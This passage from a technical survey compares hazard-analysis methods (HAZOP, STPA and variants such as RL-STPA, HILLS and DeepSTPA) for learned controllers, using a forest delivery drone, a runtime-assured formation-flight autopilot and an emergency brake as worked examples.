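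The published studies give little support for long lists of guide words. In the PHRIENDS project, applying "as well as" to the contents of messages produced 71 deviations, and the analyst found a useful interpretation for two of them. Applying "other than" to the same attribute produced 112, of which 98 had a useful interpretation. Different words also led repeatedly to the same hazards. Guiochet considers this harmless because the aim is to find hazards by any route, but the repetition still takes up the team's time. None of these studies compared analyses with and without a particular word, so nobody knows which words helped the team find hazards it would otherwise have missed.

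A practical rule is to add a guide word only if it leads to a test that no existing row would prompt. "Intermittent" and "inconsistent" both meet this rule. Across five attributes and seven nodes, they add 70 prompts to the original 385. The team can offset some of the extra time by dropping combinations such as "before" with "confidence".

### Guide words for ethical hazards

For some harms, changing the standard of comparison matters more than changing the guide words. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, propose a family of methods called X-HAZOP. The version for ethical hazards uses the words "early", "late", "never", "as well as", "reverse", "more", "less" and "opposite", most of which are standard. However, the team compares the system with what its users expect instead of with a design. Menon and Rainer chose this comparison because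 believing that a system is biased can harm people, even if it is not.

In a first trial, five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis discussed Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. The guide word "more" led them to identify hazards including loss of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence. Erosion of confidence does not appear in the usual lists of ethical hazards. "Opposite" led them to identify deception and loss of trust.

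The trial was small, and the group ran out of time before trying every combination. The participants thought they would have missed some of the hazards without the method, but no second group tried to find them without guide words. The participants also found the open discussion afterwards the most useful part, so the exact guide words may matter less than having a structured reason to talk. The list still needs editing because "reverse" and "opposite" overlap, and the definition of "reverse" refers to a writer's intent, apparently left over from a related method for critiquing fiction.

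For the delivery drone, the relevant expectations include those of people who never ordered anything. Someone who lives under the route may expect the drone to see obstacles but not to store pictures of their bedroom. Combining "more" with "recording" would put the stored pictures on the worksheet, even though they break none of the drone's safety limits. But after a year of daily flights, the same person may expect to be filmed, and the recording would no longer count as a deviation, though it would still be harmful. The team should ask people what they would accept as well as what they expect.

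## Finding unsafe control actions in the control loop

A HAZOP team that applies the guide word "more" to thrust needs to know how much thrust would have been right. STPA analysts instead check whether a command leads to a hazard in the situation where the controller gives it. For example, an analyst can tell that full forward power leads to a hazard when a tree is 2 m ahead, even without knowing the best command.

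STPA also needs fewer documents. Analysts start with a list of losses and hazards and a rough control structure, which they refine as the design develops. For the delivery drone, the first version needs only three boxes: an operator who sets the destination, the policy, and the drone with its motors. Commands pass down from box to box, and sensor readings return to the policy. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against assuming that specified functions are safe and correct, so a missing or faulty specification for the policy does not delay the analysis.

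When the controller in the control loop is a neural policy, analysts can list its unsafe actions fairly easily but will struggle later to explain why they would occur. In a conventional controller, they can examine the process model, the controller's internal record of the state of whatever it controls. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes might come on during take-off because the software has wrongly recorded that the aircraft is landing. A neural policy keeps no such record in a form that people can read.

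### Four types of unsafe action

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard it leads to. The illustrative entries below cover one command, braking. As in the HAZOP worksheet, the drone is flying through forest at 8 m/s and must start full braking (10 m/s²) at least 3.45 m from a tree. In every row except the second, other trees block the way to either side.

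| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The policy does not brake when a tree is 3.45 m ahead | H-1 |
| Given | The policy brakes hard while another drone follows 2 m behind | H-1 |
| Given, but too weakly | The policy brakes at only 5 m/s² when a tree is 4 m ahead | H-1 |
| Too late | The policy starts full braking 0.1 seconds after passing the 3.45 m point | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | The policy stops braking at 4 m/s with a tree 0.5 m ahead | H-1 |

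The table has five rows for four types because Leveson and Thomas treat a command of the wrong size as a form of "given". They also include commands in the wrong direction, such as uneven braking that turns an aircraft on the runway. "Stopped too soon" applies only to commands that last for some time. If a controller sends separate "start" and "stop" commands, the analysis covers the same fault as a "stop" command that comes too early.

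Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but that claim does not extend to the contexts in which they occur. A team could consider all four types for braking and never think of the drone behind. If the analysts describe the surroundings by six features, such as speed, wind and the gap on each side, and give each three levels, every command has 729 possible contexts.

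The list should also include unsafe actions that a safeguard would catch. Leveson and Thomas reason that the safeguard may not work in the worst case, and that engineers would not deliberately design a controller to depend on it.

### Deciding when a command was needed

Withholding a command is unsafe only if the command was needed, and someone has to judge when it was needed. Suppose the drone is flying at 8 m/s, is 3 m from a single tree, and has not braked. It can no longer stop in time, but if it can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², it can move 0.5 m to the side in 0.32 seconds while travelling about 2.5 m forward. If 0.5 m is enough to clear the tree, the drone can still swerve, so the missing brake command has not yet made a hazard unavoidable. If trees on both sides blocked the swerve, the same missing command would have been unsafe.

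A team can treat a command as necessary when every alternative would lead to a hazard under the worst conditions the team has agreed to consider. To apply this rule, the team needs a list of alternatives, a model of how the drone moves, and a decision about how strong a gust to allow for. Two teams that assumed different gust strengths could disagree about whether the same flight contained an unsafe action.

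STPA therefore still needs a reference, which it puts in the description of the context as limits on quantities such as distance and time. Leveson and Thomas leave some of these limits open in their own examples, such as an automatic brake that acts too late if it starts more than "TBD" seconds after touchdown. Engineers can fill in that number from the runway length and landing speed, but the equivalent limit for a drone flying among trees is different for each tree.

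### RL-STPA

Senczyszyn and colleagues developed RL-STPA for policies that analysts cannot divide into separate control elements. (The similarly named *STPA-RL* (2024) does the reverse, training an agent to search for loss scenarios in a conventional system, in this case the screen doors on a railway platform.) RL-STPA has seven steps:

1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints, as in ordinary STPA.
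2. Divide the mission into subtasks. These replace the control diagram. Analysts can find them from the phases of recorded missions, from groups of states that produce similar activations (the numbers that units inside the network output), or from expert judgement.
3. Train the policy on the whole mission under randomly varied conditions, then evaluate it on each subtask separately. The measurements include success rate, smallest clearance and smoothness of control.
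4. Identify the unsafe control actions in each subtask.
5. Look for loss scenarios by examining failed runs, relating failures to conditions, and repeating the runs with disturbances such as sensor noise, delay and wind.
6. Derive safety requirements, which can be limits on where the policy may operate or changes to its training.
7. Make the changes, retrain the policy and return to step 2, until the results meet the safety criteria.

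The central idea is to train on the whole mission but evaluate in parts. One reward covers the entire flight during training. For the obstacle-avoidance tests, the researchers used a separate score that considers only clearance:

$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the minimum separation and $d_{\text{lidar}}$ is the measured distance to the obstacle. With a threshold of 0.25 m, a drone 0.10 m from a tree scores −3. Under the formula as printed, a drone 1 m away would score 15, so the researchers presumably applied it only below the threshold.

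They divided the drone's mission into three subtasks: take-off and point-to-point navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. In the obstacle-avoidance test, the drone starts a fixed distance from an obstacle, with the target on the far side, and has to reach the same distance beyond it. The researchers ran 20 trials in each condition and identified four unsafe actions:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
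|---|---|---|
| Not given | The policy does not avoid a critical obstacle as the drone approaches | H-1, too close to an obstacle |
| Given | The policy makes an avoidance manoeuvre when no obstacle is present | H-3, no recovery from an excessive manoeuvre |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The policy does not start avoiding the obstacle in time to do so safely | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The policy does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough to keep a safe distance | H-1 |

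The words "critical", "in time" and "strongly enough" leave the difficult judgements unstated. The table gives no speeds or distances, so another analyst could not use it to decide whether a particular flight contained an unsafe action.

The last row is also in the wrong place. It describes the strength of the manoeuvre, which Leveson and Thomas would put under "given", so the table has no entry about duration. A drone that turns back towards its target before its rear rotors have passed the trunk would fit none of the four descriptions well. The table also has no row for avoiding an obstacle too strongly, although the researchers found both weak and excessive manoeuvres in medium wind, where success fell to 55%. A team could fix this by adding rows for excessive avoidance, stopping too soon and continuing too long.

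### Does the policy follow the subtasks?

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) describe subtasks as a way to extract control elements from an end-to-end process in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, the slides from an earlier presentation. Their demonstration does not fully support this claim. They chose the drone's subtasks by hand from the phases of successful missions and did not report any grouping of activations, so the results give no evidence that the network handles obstacle avoidance as a separate subtask.

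The division does not quite match the mission either. The drone may need to avoid obstacles in any phase, since H-1 includes other aircraft, which it could meet in open air or during descent. Using only successful missions also leaves out states that occur mainly in failed ones, such as tumbling after a rotor clips a branch. H-3 concerns failure to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, but none of the three subtasks is about recovery.

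One could object that this reintroduces the modular design that the developers avoided. The analysts draw three boxes, test each one, and then reason as though the policy itself were divided that way. Leveson and Thomas criticise older methods for treating systems with interacting parts like this.

How serious the problem is depends partly on whether the policy has memory. Without memory, the policy responds only to the current observation, so an isolated test shows how it would behave on a mission as long as the observations match. A test that starts at 3 m/s is weak evidence of how a drone that normally reaches the trees at 12 m/s will behave. To match mission conditions, the team can record the states in which the drone first meets an obstacle on complete missions, then start the isolated tests from those states. If the policy has memory, the tests would also need to reproduce the preceding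 few seconds of observations.

The subtasks can be useful even if nothing inside the network corresponds to them. If the drone hits a tree in an obstacle-avoidance test, the policy did produce that behaviour from that starting state. Passing every subtask test is weaker evidence of safety, because a fault may appear only when the drone carries speed or a bad position from one subtask into the next. Teams should therefore use subtasks to decide where to look for faults, and also test complete missions.

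### A neural autopilot for formation flight

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) instead kept the network as a single untrusted box, with a more understandable controller after it. Before anyone had built the system, they analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a wingman aircraft flies itself into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft.

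A neural network trained by reinforcement learning sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands. A runtime filter changes any command that would cause a collision or take the wingman outside the geofence, the boundary of the permitted area. A separate envelope monitor gives control to a safety pilot on board if the aircraft exceeds a limit, such as one on airspeed or roll. The pilot can also take over at any time. A control selector passes either the filtered command or the pilot's command to the aircraft.

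The researchers list five accidents, which is their word for losses: death or injury (A1), damage to property on the ground (A2), damage to or destruction of the aircraft (A3), the consequences of entering prohibited airspace (A4), and failure to achieve the mission's goals (A5). They link these to six hazards:

| Hazard | Possible accidents |
|---|---|
| H1: Aircraft comes too close to other aircraft or terrain | A1, A2, A3 |
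| H2: Aircraft loses control | A1, A2, A3 |
| H3: Aircraft leaves the permitted airspace | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
| H4: Aircraft manoeuvres so aggressively that it harms the pilot or exceeds structural limits | A1, A2, A3 |
| H5: Aircraft does not keep its data until someone can download it | A5 |
| H6: Aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | A5 |

They also define four soft constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced. One is that the wingman should stay out of the lead aircraft's jet wash, the disturbed air behind its engines. Crossing it quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can cause wear or loss of control. They suggest using these constraints as penalties in training. They also list 14 common-cause scenarios, such as a GPS dropout or a distracted pilot.

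Counting repeated entries once, their tables contain 69 unsafe actions and 86 requirements:

| Signal | Unsafe actions | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Network to filter | 4 | 5 |
| Filter to control selector | 5 | 16 |
| Control selector to aircraft | 4 | 9 |
| Aircraft's reports of its state | 3 | 3 |
| Safety pilot to control selector | 5 | 5 |
| Envelope monitor to control selector | 4 | 4 |
| Envelope monitor to pilot | 2 | 2 |
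| Lead aircraft to wingman | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 69 | 86 |

These totals are a poor measure of how many distinct dangers the study found. Most of the 42 entries for the lead aircraft come from applying "incorrect" and "not provided" to one piece of data after another, including its airspeed, fuel and wind readings. Some text was evidently copied between rows. Under the fuel requirement, for example, the lead aircraft must report an unreasonable fuel reading as an invalid orientation rate. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress.

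Only four of the unsafe actions come from the network: it sends an unsafe command, sends no command, sends a command too early or too late, or does not send its data to the recorder. The researchers give one cause for the unsafe command, training that ignored safety constraints, and one requirement, which is to train with penalties, with the filter in place, or both. But the drone's reward includes a collision penalty and still favours risky shortcuts, so penalties alone do not make a network safe. The other four requirements cover faults, warnings, data recording and clock synchronisation, and could apply to almost any flight software.

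### How the runtime filter works

Most of the detailed safety specification is in the filter. Hobbs and colleagues write its calculation as

$$u_{\text{act}}(x) = \arg\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,M$$

Here $x$ is the state of the aircraft, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the network's command, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the filter sends on. The filter finds the command closest to the network's that satisfies all $M$ safety constraints. If the network's command already satisfies them, the filter passes it through unchanged.

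Each constraint is built from a function $h_i(x)$ that is zero or positive when the aircraft is in a safe state. It is not enough for this function to measure distance, because an aircraft can be just outside the minimum separation but closing too fast to avoid breaking it. The engineers have to choose $h_i$ so that, from any state where it is zero or positive, some available command will keep it that way. They then require

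$$BC_i(x,u) = L_f h_i(x) + L_g h_i(x)\,u + \alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0$$

The first two terms add up to the rate of change of $h_i$: $L_f h_i$ comes from the aircraft's existing motion, and $L_g h_i\,u$ comes from the command. The function $\alpha$ is zero at the edge of the safe region and increases deeper inside it, so the safety margin can shrink quickly when the aircraft is far from danger but cannot shrink at all at the edge.

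The stopping-distance rule for the delivery drone shows how the numbers work. Let $d$ be the distance to a tree straight ahead, $v$ the drone's speed and $u$ its forward acceleration, so that braking is negative. The drone can stop in time if

$$h = d - 0.25 - \frac{v^2}{20} \ge 0$$

With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the constraint becomes $-v - 0.1vu + 2h \ge 0$. At 8 m/s it gives these limits:

| Distance to tree | $h$ | Largest acceleration the filter allows |
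|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.55 | 6.4 m/s² |
| 5 m | 1.55 | −6.1 m/s² |
| 3.45 m | 0 | −10 m/s² |
| 3 m | −0.45 | −11.1 m/s², more than the drone can brake |

If the policy commands braking at 2 m/s² when the tree is 5 m away, the filter increases it to 6.1 m/s². At the same distance, the filter would not change a command of 8 m/s².

The function $h$ defines when braking is needed, which the word "critical" in the drone's table of unsafe actions leaves open. Engineers can check the function on paper, debate the braking figure or the margin, and see what it omits. This version accounts only for braking, so it would slow the drone for a tree that the policy was about to pass safely. Allowing for swerves would require a more complicated function and a reliable map of the gaps between trees.

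Putting a filter after the network therefore shifts much of the specification work to the filter. Someone still has to set the minimum separation, the boundaries and $\alpha$, and supply an accurate model of how the aircraft responds to commands. This work is more manageable because it covers a few hazards instead of every decision in the flight, but it leaves everything else to the network. In Have Leash, the filter prevents collisions and boundary violations, but a wingman that circled safely and never joined the formation would satisfy both constraints.

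### Hazards that the filter adds

The filter can issue a dangerous command itself, or fail to issue a safe one. The main cases in the study include:

| Problem | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| The calculation takes too long and the command arrives late | Require a solution within part of each time frame |
| The filter cannot find a safe command | Alert the safety pilot |
| Position reports are wrong, so the correction is wrong | Compare reports with recent values and aircraft limits |
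| Avoiding a collision overstresses the aircraft or injures the pilot | Keep corrections within structural, flight and human limits |
| A correction takes the wingman into jet wash | Have the safety pilot watch for it |
| The filter sends speed in feet per second but the selector expects knots | Use the same units and data format |
| Someone turns the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close | Give a warning before the filter restarts |

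An unnecessary correction can also end a test early, or spoil it by preventing the network from flying as intended. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers need to set acceptable rates for both missed dangers and false alarms, but they do not suggest values.

Two of the responses in the table rely directly on the safety pilot, as do many requirements elsewhere in the study. Hobbs and colleagues describe the filter as completely independent of the network, but both receive position reports from the same airframe. If a report puts the lead aircraft 200 m from its true position, the network may steer towards the reported position and the filter may not intervene. The pilot and the test engineer on board can check the instruments against what they see outside, so either might notice the error.

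The delivery drone has no pilot, so its developers could not copy this arrangement unchanged. They would need a second way to detect obstacles, or a safe automatic response to doubtful readings. Landing might be a good response in open country, but it would be a poor one above a dense forest. The study's aircraft would also fly in much easier conditions than the drone, in daylight and good weather, with preplanned manoeuvres and no other traffic nearby except perhaps a camera plane. The drone's filter would have to handle thousands of branches, some of which its LiDAR may not detect.

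### What other STPA studies model

Analysts normally treat the learned part as one box. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found 144 papers that matched their search terms and selected 31 that applied STPA to such systems. Road vehicles were the most common subject, and others included ships, drones and robots that work beside people.

Of the 31 studies, 29 modelled only the system in operation, and the other two also modelled its development. In all 31, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole hardware or software component. An analyst working this way might record that a drone's policy brakes too late, but the control structure would contain no reward function, simulator or training run to examine for the reason. Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension that adds the training process and the layers of the network. The formation-flight study is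 not among the 31, but it follows much the same pattern as those studies, treating training as a possible cause rather than as a control loop.

All 31 studies produced safety requirements, but only four produced test cases. The lack of test cases is a weakness when the controller is learned, because engineers cannot check a requirement such as "brake in time" by reading the policy. They have to turn it into tests with particular speeds, distances and obstacles.

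The survey does not show how well STPA works on learned controllers. Its search terms included robotics and autonomous systems in general, and the selected studies cover a smart television and an automatic crane, so some may involve little or no machine learning. Seventeen of the 31 studies changed STPA or combined it with another method, which suggests that many analysts found the basic version insufficient for their purpose. But those changes were often unrelated to learning, and several added security or privacy to the analysis.

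### Choosing STPA, HAZOP or both

Leveson and Thomas say in their handbook that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many others, at much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, and she and Thomas cite workshop presentations for this claim without giving the figures. They do not say whether any of the comparisons involved a learned controller. The choice of method should depend more on what the team has to work with than on these comparisons.

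| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The team is still deciding what the controller will do | STPA | It needs only losses, hazards and a rough control structure |
| One policy goes directly from sensor readings to motor commands | STPA | Nobody can state the correct command, but people can identify hazardous ones |
| A sensor, data link or power supply has a specified range | HAZOP | The specification gives each guide word a clear meaning |
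| A conventional controller uses a learned detector | Both | STPA covers the vehicle's actions; HAZOP covers errors in the detector's output |
| A runtime filter follows the policy | Both | STPA finds conflicts between the two; HAZOP examines the filter's inputs and settings |

When using both STPA and HAZOP, it makes sense to begin with STPA. Its list of unsafe actions gives the HAZOP team a reason to focus on certain signals instead of working through every combination of guide word and attribute. If STPA identifies late braking as an unsafe action, for example, the team can go straight to the worksheet row for late LiDAR readings. At 8 m/s, a 50-millisecond delay means the tree is 0.4 m closer than it appears. A runtime filter relying on those readings would order full braking at an apparent distance of 3.45 m, when the tree was actually 3.05 m away and the drone needed 3.2 m to stop.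 To keep the 0.25 m clearance despite the delay, engineers would have to increase the margin in $h$ to 0.65 m at that speed.

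## Extending the analysis to training and to the network's internals

If the delivery drone brakes too late even though its LiDAR readings arrive on time and its motors work, the cause may lie in its training. The simulator may have contained only thick trees, the reward may not have penalized near misses, or training may have stopped too soon. Qi and colleagues argue that analysts cannot fully trace such causes by observing failures in operation.

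Training is also easier to compare with an intent than the policy is, because someone decided how thin the simulated branches should be and how many steps to train for, while no one specified what the drone should do at a particular tree. A HAZOP team can consider deviations from those training decisions as it would consider deviations from the intended flow rate in a pipe.

### Guide words for the training process

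*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that training data or a simulator should have. For the drone, relevance means the simulated sensors match the real ones, and accuracy means the simulated drone moves like the real one. Completeness means the simulator covers the operating envelope, and balance means training explores it widely and returns to situations where necessary. The team also writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, which analysts can work from.

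Past mistakes can suggest deviations. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) classified the faults that developers meet in reinforcement learning by examining 2,787 forum posts, bug reports and code changes. All rows except the first in this illustrative worksheet adapt faults from their classification.

| Node and intent | Deviation | Possible effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated forest: branches down to 1 cm thick | Part of: branches under 2 cm are missing | A rotor strikes a thin branch |
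| Starting states: random positions and speeds | No: every flight starts at rest on one pad | Poor recovery after a gust |
| Input scaling: divide distances by 30 m | Other than: the flight software divides by 20 m | A tree 4 m away seems to be 6 m away |
| Discount factor: 0.99 | Less: 0.9 | Late braking |
| Training length: 20 million steps | Less: 5 million steps | Poor handling of rare situations |
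| Action choice in service: random, as in training | Other than: always the most likely action | Behaviour that validation did not cover |

Setting the discount factor too low is an example of a process deviation that can lead to a hazard. At 8 m/s, with 50 commands a second, a tree 3.45 m ahead is about 22 steps away. A collision penalty at that distance keeps about 80% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 10% with 0.9. Training with 0.9 therefore gives the policy a much weaker incentive to start braking in time.

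A value stated in the plan may still be unsafe. The developers may have chosen 20 million steps because the average score had stopped rising, even though the policy still handled rare encounters poorly. Thomas and colleagues call several of the faults they list "suboptimal", including some choices of reward and discount factor, and a setting can be suboptimal even when it matches the plan. The worksheet should therefore record why the team chose each value.

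To learn what a deviation does, the team can introduce it deliberately and retrain the controller. This is a form of mutation testing, in which engineers plant faults to see whether their tests detect them. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 types of fault and implemented eight in a tool. They tried it on four simulated tasks, including parking a car and controlling a humanoid robot, and report that it distinguished strong test generators from weak ones. Their aim was to judge tests, but a hazard team could also measure how each fault changes the drone's clearance.

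Testing a fault takes a lot of computation because reinforcement learning can give different results from different random starting points, so each fault needs several training runs. Testing six faults with five runs each would take 30 runs, or up to 600 million steps for the drone, plus several fault-free runs for comparison. A team would probably reserve this testing for faults that are both plausible and hard to detect by inspection.

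The search can also start from a failed test and work back to its cause. According to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), on which Imrie and colleagues based their process, a team whose model fails verification may have to return to training, the data or the requirements. In Imrie and colleagues' example, a HAZOP showed that a delivery vehicle's goods were at substantial risk after about 20 time steps in unsafe zones. If the trained vehicle exceeded that limit, the developers could check whether the simulator had placed too few unsafe zones between the vehicle and its goal.

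### HILLS

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) combines these questions with an ordinary HAZOP of the system. The researchers developed their method, HILLS, on an autonomous underwater vehicle that searches for a dock and steers into it. The vehicle's camera images go to YOLO, a widely used object detector, whose output is used for localisation and path planning.

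The method has three levels:

| Level | Subject | Nodes in the underwater study |
|---|---|---|
| System | The vehicle in operation | User, hardware, data transmission |
| Lifecycle | How people build and deploy the model | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, hyperparameter setting, deployment, localisation |
| Inner | The structure of the network | Feature extraction, object detection |

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. At the inner level, analysts treat each layer as a node if the network has five or fewer layers, and group the layers into blocks by function if it has more.

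The researchers call a deviation at the lower two levels a latent hazard, because it can cause harm only through the vehicle's hardware. They changed the meaning of three standard guide words and added five:

| Guide word | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Redefined | A structure, definition or setting is incomplete |
| Less, more | Redefined | The amount of data is smaller or larger |
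| Wrong | New | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | New | A data value or flow is invalid and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | New | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | New | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | New | Nobody can label part of the data |

"Perturbed" is the most useful addition because none of the standard words prompts a team to think about attackers. "Incomplete" largely repeats "part of". "Wrong" is easy to apply to a label, which someone can compare with the picture, but a team can apply it to a learning rate only if they already know the right value.

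These rows come from the study:

| Level and node | Deviation | Hazard, latent hazard or threat | Cause | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: data transmission | No action | Erratic trajectory | Sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a backup |
| Lifecycle: labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Person makes a labelling mistake | Check labels against the true objects |
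| Lifecycle: data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Check where the data came from |
| Lifecycle: preprocessing | Part of data cleaning | Incorrect data ranges | Incomplete cleaning | Check the range of values |
| Inner: feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable kernel size | Match the kernel to the size of the data set |
| Inner: feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Units stuck at zero | Learning rate too large | Choose a suitable learning rate |

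(The kernel size is the width of the image patch that a layer examines at once.) A HAZOP of the vehicle alone would identify only "misclassification", whereas the labelling row, at the lifecycle level, points to a mistake that someone can look for and correct.

Analysts work downwards and can skip the inner level once they have found and dealt with every hazard above it. Qi and colleagues justify this by assuming that higher-level fixes are easier, which is often reasonable because adding a backup sensor may be simpler than redesigning a network. But a team cannot know that it has found every hazard. A failure that the upper levels do not explain is a better reason to examine the inner level.

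The underwater vehicle also uses deep reinforcement learning to plan its motion, but for lack of space the paper covers only perception. The study is therefore weak evidence that HILLS works for learned controllers, because a poor steering command, unlike a wrong label for a dock, may have no single correct replacement.

### Linking the three levels

HILLS uses guide words to suggest links between levels. "No action" by the vehicle and "no localisation" in the lifecycle both contain "no", so the team should ask whether one causes the other. This link is plausible because a vehicle that has lost its position may stop steering. Wrong labels could also stop it steering, but the method would not suggest that link because the two share no guide word. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and that the technique works only if analysts use the same ones.

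They also contradict themselves on the direction of cause. Under their linking rule, the higher-level deviation is the likely cause of the lower-level one, but elsewhere they trace the vehicle's hazards to mistakes in training. It would be more reliable to follow the data and ask, for each latent hazard, which model it affects and how that would change the vehicle's behavior.

Qi and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to quantify the links between threats, causes and mitigations. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join related variables, and tables give the probability of each variable for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. The published probabilities are illustrative, and Qi and colleagues say that experts would have to supply real ones.

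The diagnosis depends heavily on those estimates. In an invented example, suppose a detector has low accuracy exactly when its labels are wrong or its kernel size is unsuitable, and the two faults occur independently. If experts estimate a 20% chance of wrong labels and a 10% chance of an unsuitable kernel size, the probability of low accuracy is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Once the team observes low accuracy, the probability of wrong labels rises to 0.20/0.28, or 71%, and that of an unsuitable kernel size to 36%. If the experts had instead estimated a 5% chance of wrong labels, these probabilities would be 34% and 69%, and the team would check the kernel size first. Without records from past projects, the network's output mostly restates the experts' opinions as numbers.

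### DeepSTPA on an emergency brake

A year later, Qi and colleagues extended STPA in a similar way with DeepSTPA. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network. The network estimates the future reward of each action, called its Q-value, and the controller normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The baseline, an earlier STPA study of an emergency brake, modelled sensors, a controller and actuators. DeepSTPA adds the developers as controllers of the training process. They design the reward and the simulated scenarios, configure the network and its training, evaluate the result and deploy it. DeepSTPA also analyses the network layer by layer. It divides the type "given" into the subcategories "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed".

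| Unsafe control action | Where it arises | Would ordinary STPA find it? |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: Developer designs an incomplete reward | Environment preparation | No |
| UCA-2: Developer chooses wrong hyperparameters | Training | No |
| UCA-3: Controller does not give the correct braking signal | Operation | Yes |
| UCA-4: Kernel or stride is too large, so a layer extracts too little information | Inside the network | No |
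| UCA-5: Estimated Q-value differs from the true maximum | Inside the network | No |

The stride is how far the kernel moves from one patch to the next. These extra hazards can all contribute to the same three losses in the study: damage to the car, damage to its surroundings, and injury.

The developer entries fit STPA well because a developer issues a reward function, receives test results as feedback and can then correct the function, much as an operator adjusts a machine. UCA-1 would be more useful if it included a context, as in "the developer omits a near-miss penalty for a car that will drive among pedestrians".

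UCA-5 is much harder to use because almost every learned estimate differs somewhat from the true value, but a difference is dangerous only when it changes the ranking of actions in a situation that calls for braking. Suppose the true values are −2 for braking and −5 for coasting. If the network overestimates both by 4, it still ranks braking first. If it overestimates only coasting by 4, coasting scores −1 and the car fails to brake.

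The proposed remedies for UCA-5 are also general: more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, reuse of stored experience, and reward shaping. The control diagram already contains a buffer for stored experience. Careless reward shaping can itself create hazards, as the published driving rewards showed.

Qi and colleagues rate ordinary STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but with more time and difficulty. They give no hazard counts, and no separate team repeated the analysis. Ordinary STPA could also have modelled the developers if analysts had included them in the control structure, so the difference in ratings reflects DeepSTPA's wider scope more than a better technique.

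### Why weights make poor nodes

Most causes at the inner level of HILLS and DeepSTPA are settings that developers choose, such as the number of layers, the kernel size and the learning rate. These settings have stated values, and a team could examine them along with the rest of the training process. But they do not include the fitted parameters, which determine what the policy does.

Consider a small policy with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 4 motor outputs. Each unit has one weight per input and an additional parameter called a bias:

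| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 × 64 + 64 | 1,344 |
| Second | 64 × 64 + 64 | 4,160 |
| Output | 64 × 4 + 4 | 260 |
| Total | | 5,764 |

Applying the seven basic HAZOP guide words to each parameter gives 40,348 prompts. At five minutes per prompt, the meetings would last about 3,360 hours, or 84 working weeks.

A computer could work through the list much faster, setting each weight to zero for "no" and flipping its sign for "reverse". The results would still be hard to interpret. If a weight is 0.37, no document specifies what its value should be, so "more" could mean 0.38 or 37. Its effect also depends on other weights. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged. So does swapping two units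 in a layer along with their connections. The same weight value can therefore have a different role in another network, even if both networks fly the drone identically.

Changing one weight at a time can also hide a fault. Suppose two units each add 1.5 to a braking signal when a tree is near, and the drone brakes if the total exceeds 1. Removing either unit leaves 1.5, so the drone still brakes and the worksheet lists both deviations as harmless. Removing both leaves zero, so the drone doesn't brake and hits the tree. Testing every pair of parameters with every pair of guide words would take about 814 million prompts, and some faults may involve hundreds of weights.

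### Learned features as nodes

Interpretability researchers study what networks compute internally, and they may have found a better unit. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that tends to appear together with something people can name, such as "gripper near the bowl". One way to find features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activity $x$ of a layer as

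$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a fixed pattern, $\alpha_i$ is its current strength, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder learns by minimising $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i$. The first term keeps $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that a few features describe the layer at any moment.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used this method on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fixed a list of concepts in advance and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active. They then checked the names on new attempts at the tasks.

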